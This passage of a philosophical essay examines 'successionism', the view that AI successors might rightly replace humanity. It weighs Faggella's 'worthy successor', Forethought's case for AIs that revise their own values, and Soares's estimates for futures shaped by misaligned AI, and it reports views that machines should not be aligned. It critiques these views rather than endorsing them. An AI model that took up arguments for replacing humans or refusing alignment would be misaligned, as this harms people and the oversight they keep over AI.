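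### What would make a successor worthy?

Even judges with no stake in the answer would need to know what to look for. Daniel Faggella, who runs an AI research firm and hosts a podcast called The Trajectory, has made the most sustained attempt to work this out. He wants people to ask what should come after us, and to define and create a "worthy successor". In his notes for the podcast, he describes this as a search for posthuman intelligences that "deserve to steer the future beyond humanity".

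The idea of a worthy successor improves on Moravec and Sutton because it allows that a successor may not deserve to replace us. In *AI After Us*, Wright (2026) and Faggella discuss the traits of a worthy successor, whether it matters that an AI is sentient, and which kinds of succession we should avoid. Many successionists require less. Vox's *The people who actually want AI to replace humanity* (2026) describes them as people who think that AIs could become our moral superiors, and that it is therefore wrong to keep the machines down or even to align them with human values. But if they refuse to shape a machine's values, they can't cite that shaping as a reason to trust it. They would need some other reason to think the machine was our superior, which again requires a standard for judging it.

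Faggella mocks the idea that humans should stay in charge forever as an "Eternal Hominid Kingdom". In a tweet that Kulveit quotes, he writes that "dumb apes forever" would be a bad ending for life on Earth. In another he writes of a kind of being "that is above man as man is above rodents". This comparison makes it seem hopeless for humans to judge whether such a being is worthy. A mouse judging humans would probably go by the food they put out, and would not understand that the cheese in a mousetrap was there to kill it.

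He could reply that we can recognise a few traits that matter in a successor without understanding everything about it. He calls what matters most "potentia", a Latin word for power or capacity, and thinks that human happiness and love are trivial beside what is possible. His critics object that standards of this sort, when pushed to the limit, are best met by things that nobody would give up the human race for. On one precise definition, the complexity of a thing is the length of the shortest computer program that could produce it. The most complex thing of a given size is then random noise, rather than the brains and cities that people usually have in mind when they say complexity gives things value. If the standard is entropy, the best outcome is for everything to disperse into a cloud of gas, and if it is the opposite of entropy, the best outcome is for everything to be frozen and still.

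The new word "potentia" doesn't solve the problem. Unless somebody defines it exactly, it is hard to see how a machine could clearly have too little of it, and if somebody does, we will probably find an equally silly way to have a lot of it.

Critics make a related point by imagining an offer to replace a forest with greener plastic plants and louder mechanical birds. You might not be able to list everything you would miss, but you would be right to refuse. Defenders of successionism find this unfair, since nobody thinks plastic plants are an improvement. They would rather compare the forest to a living one with taller trees, more animals and no ticks, which almost anyone would prefer. The defenders are right that some replacements would be better, but we know the second forest is better because we have spent time in forests and know what we like about them. Nobody has that kind of experience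 with a world of posthuman minds.

Faggella's critics also apply his outlook to love. He has written about AI girlfriends, and recommends the kind that would spur men to concentrate and work harder. The critics think this leaves out nearly everything that people value in love. An error about relationships wouldn't prove him wrong about the cosmos, but if a standard for judging whole civilisations gives a strange answer about two people, we have some reason to distrust its other answers, which are much harder to check.

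One defence of Faggella is that he is posing a question, not offering a formula for maximising potentia, as his critics assume. On this reading, life should go on becoming richer and more varied in ways that respect individuals, and we should ask what sort of process we want to shape the future, including whether it should be democratic, how widely it should spread power, and whether it will stay open to the possibility that it is wrong. These questions don't presuppose that AIs will take our place. Carlsmith takes a similar line in a later episode, The Trajectory's *Joe Carlsmith*, whose title names as the successor a wiser civilisation helped by AI, rather than any one machine.

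This version is much more attractive, but only because it no longer requires replacing humans. Humans could spend thousands of years taking part in an open-minded inquiry into what should come next, and its conclusion might be that they should stay. Kulveit complains that successionists often defend the modest claim that some kind of succession might one day be desirable, then treat it as support for the successions that will happen if nobody prevents them. Faggella's question may deserve an answer, but asking it doesn't show that any of the machines companies are now building are worthy.

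The astronomer Martin Rees, who also talked to Faggella, appears to favour a simpler test, as his episode is titled "If they're conscious, we should step aside". Consciousness may be necessary for a world without humans to be worth anything, but it can't be enough, because a conscious being can still be cruel, as Genghis Khan was. Consciousness is also one of the hardest things for a creator to check.

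### Setting the test and passing it

In one way, a machine can clearly fail even when its makers wrote the standard it was built to meet. A car company may set its own safety standard and find that its new model doesn't meet it. A laboratory that wanted an honest machine might catch it lying, and honest makers would admit that they had failed.

Makers can't discover that their standard is wrong by testing their successors against it. Suppose a researcher is convinced that only intelligence gives a being worth. He builds an enormously intelligent machine, tests it, and concludes that it is the worthiest being in history. If he has overlooked something else that matters, his tests won't reveal it. A committee of eminent Victorians might have required piety, thrift and devotion to the Empire. They would have noticed at once if their machine wasn't pious, but they would have approved of one that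 shared their views on ruling India.

That machine would have agreed with the Victorians, and they could easily have taken this as confirmation. But unlike the verdict of Williams's aliens, its verdict would not have been an outside opinion.

Makers might try to avoid this problem by building machines that can correct them. Forethought, a research organisation, has set out a case for handing decisions over to AIs that reflect on their values and are willing to change them. It argues that if AIs instead lock in something close to our present values, the world will probably miss almost all the value it could have had. AIs that reflect on their values could reject the standard by which their makers chose them, as a better-educated machine might have rejected the Empire.

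But the makers would then need some way to tell a moral discovery from a fault. Suppose the machine decides that there is nothing wrong with breaking promises to the dead. It may have understood something we haven't, or its training may have gone wrong. We can't use the original standard to decide which, because the machine was meant to revise that standard. We could ask for its reasons and see whether they convince us, but a very persuasive machine might convince us whether or not it was right. Forethought considers a version of this worry, that AIs might discover moral truths so strange that we would think them bad.

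Time would help more than any single test. If people lived alongside such machines for generations, argued with them and saw how the machines behaved when they had something to gain, people would learn a good deal that laboratory tests couldn't show. Some defenders of successionism expect that people will eventually prefer a wise and funny machine to any child they might have had. They ask why, if we expect to think so in fifty years, we shouldn't think so now. One answer is that we don't yet have the fifty years of evidence, just as a medical student who is confident of passing her finals shouldn't start operating before she has taken them. Companies also sell these machines to people who like them, so we would have to be careful about what we concluded from liking them.

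Lavazza and Vilaça propose successors that would outlive us in a disaster, with an algorithm choosing which people and traits to copy. The algorithm could stop engineers from choosing their own relatives, but it could still reflect the makers' bias because someone has to tell it what to look for. If it favours the young or leaves out criminals, it does so because a person decided that it should or because it learned the preference from earlier human decisions. This bias could be harder to notice, since the engineers might more easily accept the result as fair when none of them picked anybody.

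Creators could instead use a lottery to choose which people the robots are copied from. The choice would then not depend on anyone's idea of good character, and the robots would inherit roughly the mixture of kindness and cruelty that humanity has now. Hardly anyone who wants better successors would be satisfied with that, but creators who tried to improve the mixture would be choosing traits again.

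One part of the plan does give the makers a test they didn't write. A robot that learns a particular person's memories and manners has to resemble that person, and those who knew him can judge whether it does. If his widow says "That isn't him", the makers have failed, whatever their own measurements show. Her verdict would be useful, but she could judge only the likeness, and an accurate copy of a bad man might not be a worthy successor.

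## If everything else is equal, does origin matter?

Suppose the makers build successors who are as wise, kind and happy as Williams's aliens, and outside judges agree that they are. Someone might still care that these successors come from a laboratory in California rather than from another star. Impartialists and loyalists agree about little else, but both think this should make no difference to whether we let the successors replace us. Impartialists look only at what the successors are like, and loyalists point out that they aren't human, whoever built them.

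### What impartialists look at

John Locke defined a person as a thinking, intelligent being that can consider itself as the same thinking thing at different times and places. He retold a traveller's story about a parrot that could hold a conversation, and said people would call it a very intelligent parrot but not a man. By his definition, an alien and a machine could both be persons, and for the same reason. Either might have a nature so different from ours that we couldn't live peacefully in the same territory. That would be an equally good reason to keep our distance from aliens or machines.

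Schwitzgebel and Garza reply to people who think that outsiders have no claim on us. Hobbes held that people without a common authority live in a state of war, and perhaps different species are always in that state. A follower of Hobbes could then say that humans and visiting aliens would do no wrong by killing each other for their own benefit until they had made a contract. Someone else might picture moral concern as a set of circles, with family at the centre, distant foreigners near the edge and AI systems outside. Schwitzgebel and Garza find extreme versions of these views odious. We can't excuse torturing an intelligent, conscious alien by saying that it doesn't belong to our species or society, and the same goes for a human-grade AI.

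A milder view is that species matters somewhat. They think even this makes a fetish of species membership. They imagine a society in which engineers constructed some of the members from raw materials as infants, and neither these people nor their friends know it. If the truth came out, they say, it would be "a cruel moral mistake" to care less about the constructed members. This seems right. A man who learned that his wife of thirty years was made in a factory might be angry with whoever had hidden it from him, but he would have no reason to care less about her pain.

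But the example depends on relationships as well as psychology, because the people in it are already somebody's wife, colleague or neighbour, while newly landed aliens and newly switched-on machines are strangers. Schwitzgebel and Garza can accept this, since they count social relationships, including a maker's tie to her creation, as morally relevant. On their view, origin affects who owes what to whom, but it doesn't lower anyone's basic moral standing.

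Equal standing also gives nobody the right to take another's place. Replacement could be justified on impartial grounds only if the successors had more of whatever matters. Schwitzgebel and Garza discuss this using Robert Nozick's "utility monster", a creature that gets a hundred units of pleasure from a cookie when a human gets one. Someone who wanted only to maximise pleasure would have to give the monster all the cookies, and might have to destroy humanity to make room for a network of bliss machines. We could avoid this by counting every being above a certain level of rationality equally and giving each one cookie and one vote.

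But suppose a machine can split and merge as it likes. On 1 November it becomes a million citizens, each of whom claims a cookie in unemployment benefit. On 2 November they all vote for the same candidate, and the next day they merge into one machine with a million cookies. This is a serious problem for a society that wants to treat machines as equals. But it has nothing to do with who made the machines, because aliens who could split and merge would cause the same problem.

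### What loyalists look at

Loyalists care about the distinction Locke drew with his parrot. Their loyalty depends on what kind of thing something is, whoever made it. A baby conceived in a dish with technicians' help is still human, and designing every part of a dishwasher doesn't make it human. Anyone who would resist Williams's aliens because they aren't human therefore has the same reason to resist machines that people built.

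Grau's everyday concept of a human being is looser than this, but if it could include machines that had lived among us, it could equally include aliens who had. So loyalists don't need to ask who made the newcomers, whether their concept is strict or loose.

Some opponents of successionism think that loyalists don't have to justify themselves. They hold that people may protect their own part of the universe and pursue goals simply because they have them, without showing that those goals are objectively good. On this view, people owe no apology for existing, even if something better could use the atoms they are made of. The view has some appeal, because it would be outrageous to make a family prove that the world was better with them in it before letting them keep their house.

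Critics reply that if we may pursue our goals without justifying them, AI builders and AI systems may do the same. The founders of an AI company could build the machines without giving a reason, and the machines could then claim the entire universe as their share. If nobody has to give reasons, the strongest will get their way, and in the long run they may not be human.

Defenders can answer that protecting your own things is different from taking other people's. Two neighbours can each lock their front door without conflict, but a machine that seizes the planet takes what belongs to others. This answer relies on a principle about what belongs to whom, which itself needs justifying. It also doesn't rule out peaceful losses, such as machines outbidding people for land year after year. Williams's resisters are in a better position, since they can at least offer "because we are human" as a reason.

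Some people think origin is irrelevant because neither humans nor machines of the distant future would be "us". They want to go on living themselves, but they care no more about a human civilisation ten thousand years from now than about a civilisation of machines, since they expect neither to share their values. When a critic asked one of them whether he would toss a coin to choose between having a baby and a robot, he replied in part that he doesn't believe existing robots can have conscious experiences. This reason concerns what robots are like, so it would apply equally to a robot built by aliens.

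### Two stories about machines

In 2015, at Elon Musk's 44th birthday party, Larry Page accused Musk of being a "specieist" who preferred humans to future digital life. Musk replied that he was pro-human. The blogger Scott Alexander opens *Should The Future Be Human?* (2024) with this quarrel and says he can imagine stories that would put him on either side.

In his optimistic story, AIs resemble humans but are smarter, with hopes and dreams we would recognise as such. They live peacefully with people for a while, then set off with some cyborgs to colonise the galaxy. Most humans stay behind, and may die out. The AIs remember them fondly, argue about politics, and make art that we would understand no better than a caveman would understand *Ulysses*. In the pessimistic story, a machine with no consciousness kills everyone and turns the galaxy into paperclips. It destroys all records of human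 history because they contain atoms it can use.

Humans build the machines in both stories, so human origin can't explain why Alexander finds one future acceptable and the other a catastrophe. He looks for consciousness, distinct individuals rather than a single hive mind, and art, philosophy and curiosity. Some curiosity is useful for almost any goal, since even a machine built to make paperclips would study physics. Music may be an accident of how our brains developed, and he worries that a machine optimised only for one purpose would have no music.

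He also doubts that we can avoid the problem by merging with AI. People have never merged with their swords, cars or laptops. For about ten years after a computer beat Garry Kasparov at chess, grandmasters working with programs could beat programs playing alone, but now the human partner adds nothing. If he is right, most of us can't expect to be among the successors, and we will have to judge them as beings separate from us.

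A hedonist might object that Alexander is being a snob. If the machines are full of joy, why should it matter whether they make art or merge into one mind? We don't think less of people for preferring thrillers to Proust. But many people want more from life than pleasant feelings, and would refuse to spend it attached to a device that stimulated their brains' pleasure centres. The two sides disagree about what makes a life good, and they could have the same disagreement about aliens.

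Alexander admits that he would feel some resistance even if the machines had every good quality, and he explains why with a thought experiment. Scientists detect a huge alien fleet heading for Earth and learn from its messages that the aliens plan to kill everyone and take our resources. The aliens are more advanced than we are, and presumably have hopes and dreams too. Alexander bets that even Page would say we should use a microbe or computer virus that could stop them. He adds that it would be very strange to call a Native American racist for not wanting English colonists to wipe out his people.

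He reasons that the rights to life, liberty and property take priority over comparisons of merit. In his view, aliens who would kill us for our resources are "not as superior to us as they think". He would be most willing to accept replacement by AI if it didn't want to replace us by force.

The right to resist invaders doesn't depend on deterring future ones. If the last burglar on Earth attacked a woman in her home, she would still have the right to fight back. Alexander's argument therefore works against violent machines as well as violent aliens, even if AI could replace humanity only once. That case does give us a reason to be wary of our instinct to fight invaders, which may suit a world in which resistance discourages the next invasion. His argument doesn't show what we should do if the newcomers are peaceful and people gradually stop having children. To answer that, he has to go back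 to asking what the newcomers are like.

### Caring about other minds

People can fear AI without being loyal only to their own species. Nate Soares and Eliezer Yudkowsky answer the charge of caring only about humans in *Why don’t you care about the values of any entities other than humans?*, a page accompanying their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They say they care about minds in general, including minds that run on transistors and have values nothing like ours. They feel much the same about strange minds that humanity might build as about those it might meet in space, and they think people should build superintelligence one day.

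They oppose building it now because they expect it to turn out badly for nearly everyone, human or not. Most possible minds don't value variety, and a powerful mind without that value could prevent any other civilisation from existing nearby. So anyone who wants a diverse future has to be careful about whom they hand it to. Soares and Yudkowsky compare this to the paradox of tolerance, the problem that intolerant people may destroy a society's tolerance if it tolerates everything.

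Soares illustrates this with a parable. An engineer thinks a future run by AI will be fine because he values complexity and doubts that the AI's goals will be simple. The AI burns every human for fuel, then does the same to young alien civilisations. It fills galaxies with puppet shows in which no two speeches are alike, but nobody is there to watch because even the AI has no feelings. Someone who cared only about aliens would have as much reason to stop this AI as someone who cared only about humans.

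In *Superintelligent AI is necessary for an amazing future, but far from sufficient*, which his colleague Rob Bensinger expanded from a draft and conversations, Soares responds to the objection that it seems odd to call this outlook open-minded when it judges alien futures by human standards. He replies that caring about all sentient beings is a value humans have, whether or not anyone else shares it. He imagines ant-people who trade with us only because we are too well defended for them to kill us and lay eggs in our corpses. He thinks we could still be fond of them, but if they were about to annihilate a weaker species, we should try to protect that species, and we shouldn't give up some of our compassion as a compromise with creatures who have none.

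Soares's answer suggests a different loyalty, to the best human values rather than to human beings as such. Someone with this loyalty might welcome a generous machine and resist a cruel human empire. She would still have to find out what each was like, which she couldn't do just by knowing who had made the machine.

### Origin as evidence

Even if origin didn't matter in itself, it might help us predict what successors would be like. Similarly, coming from Burgundy doesn't in itself make a wine better, but someone who can't taste it first may sensibly go by the label. Soares expects evolved minds to have more in common with ours than minds produced by anything like today's training methods. For instance, an evolved species might have learned to care about others, as ours did, because its members needed one another.

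Bensinger asked Soares to estimate how good the future would be in four scenarios. In the alien scenario, a randomly chosen species that knows how to make superintelligence do what the species wants arrives tomorrow and reshapes everything within reach. In the misaligned scenario, humans build a superintelligence that doesn't aim at what we would ideally want. A "pretty good" future is at least as good as one full of lives like that of a fairly happy person in 2022. Soares didn't use a model to produce his numbers, which he calls "very rough, unstable, and off-the-cuff". The table converts his odds to rounded percentages.

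| Who shapes the future | Utopia, weak or strong | Pretty good | Poor but conscious | Poor, little or no consciousness | Worse than nothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humans with AI that does what we would ideally want | about 100 | about 0 | about 0 | about 0 | about 0 |
| Humans who never build superintelligence | 18 | 21 | 15 | 42 | 3 |
| Aliens with AI that does what they want | 2 | 43 | 22 | 27 | 5 |
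| Misaligned AI that humans built | about 0 | about 0 | 10 | 90 | about 0 |

On these guesses, aliens have nearly an even chance of producing a future that is at least pretty good, while misaligned AI has almost none. That would reverse Moravec's view, since strangers would make better heirs than our own mind children. But the comparison is lopsided because it assumes that the aliens have controlled their machines and that we have failed to control ours. Humans also built the machines in the top row, where the future is almost certain to be wonderful, though this is close to true by definition. The best and worst futures in the table both involve AI that humans built, so who built the AI can't explain the difference between them.

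The row for humans without superintelligence suggests the same thing. Soares thinks they would have a 50% chance of losing the future to evolved aliens and a 30% chance of losing it to misaligned AI that aliens had built. The figures in that row are consistent only if he expects such an AI to be about as bad as a misaligned AI from Earth, so he apparently doesn't think it matters which species lost control of the AI.

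Having more in common with us could also make aliens worse. A paperclip machine has no interest in pain, whereas a creature that understands pain may enjoy causing it, as some humans do. Soares guesses that the overlap would help more than it hurt, but notes that we have only one example of an intelligent species. Someone might also argue that language models have more in common with us than any alien would, because they learn from our writing. In all these arguments, a mind's origin is evidence of its character, and that evidence becomes less useful as we learn about the character directly.

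### Six possible successors

We can test how much origin matters by imagining six groups who might take our place. Each already exists, is wise and benevolent, and would live equally well on Earth. Like Williams's aliens, each has concluded that gently replacing us would make the world better.

The first group is Williams's aliens. The second is AI that we built and trained on our writing. The third is AI built by aliens who had never heard of us, and by coincidence it is exactly the same program as ours. The fourth is the descendants of human colonists who left Earth in a forgotten age, and whose bodies and customs are now as strange to us as the aliens'. The fifth is aliens who picked up our broadcasts and adopted our culture, so that they celebrate birthdays, tell our jokes and argue about Kant. The sixth is aliens who created our distant ancestors but have little else in common with us.

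| Who would replace us | Impartial standard | Species loyalty | Loyalty to lineage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arriving aliens | Accept if the world goes better | Resist | Resist |
| AI we built | Accept if the world goes better | Resist | Culture counts for them, genes against |
| Identical AI that aliens built | Accept if the world goes better | Resist | Resist |
| Descendants of a lost human colony | Accept if the world goes better | Depends on whether they are still human | Genes count for them, culture against |
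| Aliens who adopted our culture | Accept if the world goes better | Resist | Culture counts for them, genes against |
| Aliens who created us | Accept if the world goes better | Resist | They are ancestors, not heirs |

Under the impartial standard, the verdict is the same in every case because the outcomes are equally good. Under species loyalty, only the colonists are a doubtful case, because it is unclear whether they are human. Of the three standards, only loyalty to lineage distinguishes the AI we built from Williams's aliens, and even that loyalty gives us more reason to favour our human children than the machines.

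Comparing the two identical AIs shows how much authorship matters by itself. Nobody could tell them apart by examining them or by living under them, but we made only one of them. Caring about that difference can make sense, just as a widow may refuse to swap her wedding ring for a perfect copy. If one of the two AIs had to replace us, we might reasonably choose the one we made.

But it is much harder to believe that we should fight the aliens' AI to the end yet let ours replace us, when exactly the same future would follow. People who would fight the aliens' AI presumably do so because they want humanity to go on, and humanity would end just as completely if ours took over. An AI's origin might be a reason to choose between two otherwise equal successors, but it seems far too minor to decide whether we should have a successor at all. The people who built our AI might still deserve serious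 blame, but we can blame them without treating their AI any differently from the aliens' identical one.

Comparing the colonists with the aliens who adopted our culture lets us consider ancestry separately from resemblance. Suppose we were dying out anyway and could leave the Earth to only one of the two groups. Someone who cared most about ancestry would choose the colonists, who are our relatives but have forgotten everything we know. Many people would probably prefer the aliens, who would at least understand what we had been trying to do.

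Hanson would count these aliens as partly our descendants. To remove that complication, imagine that they invented birthdays, the same jokes and something very like Kant's philosophy without ever hearing our broadcasts. Anyone who now switched to the colonists must have cared about passing something on, while anyone who still preferred the aliens must care about what her successors are like, not whether anyone on Earth influenced them.

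If aliens had created us, we would be in the position of the machines. The aliens couldn't demand our planet on the grounds that they made us, because we wouldn't owe it to them in return for our existence. Suppose that human explorers reached their home world and found them less clever and less happy than we are. We could hardly ask them to die out because we were their mind children. If we wanted some of their land, we would have to give them the same sort of reasons we would give any other strangers, and they would be entitled to refuse. It is hard to see why machines should be able to ask more of us because we made them.
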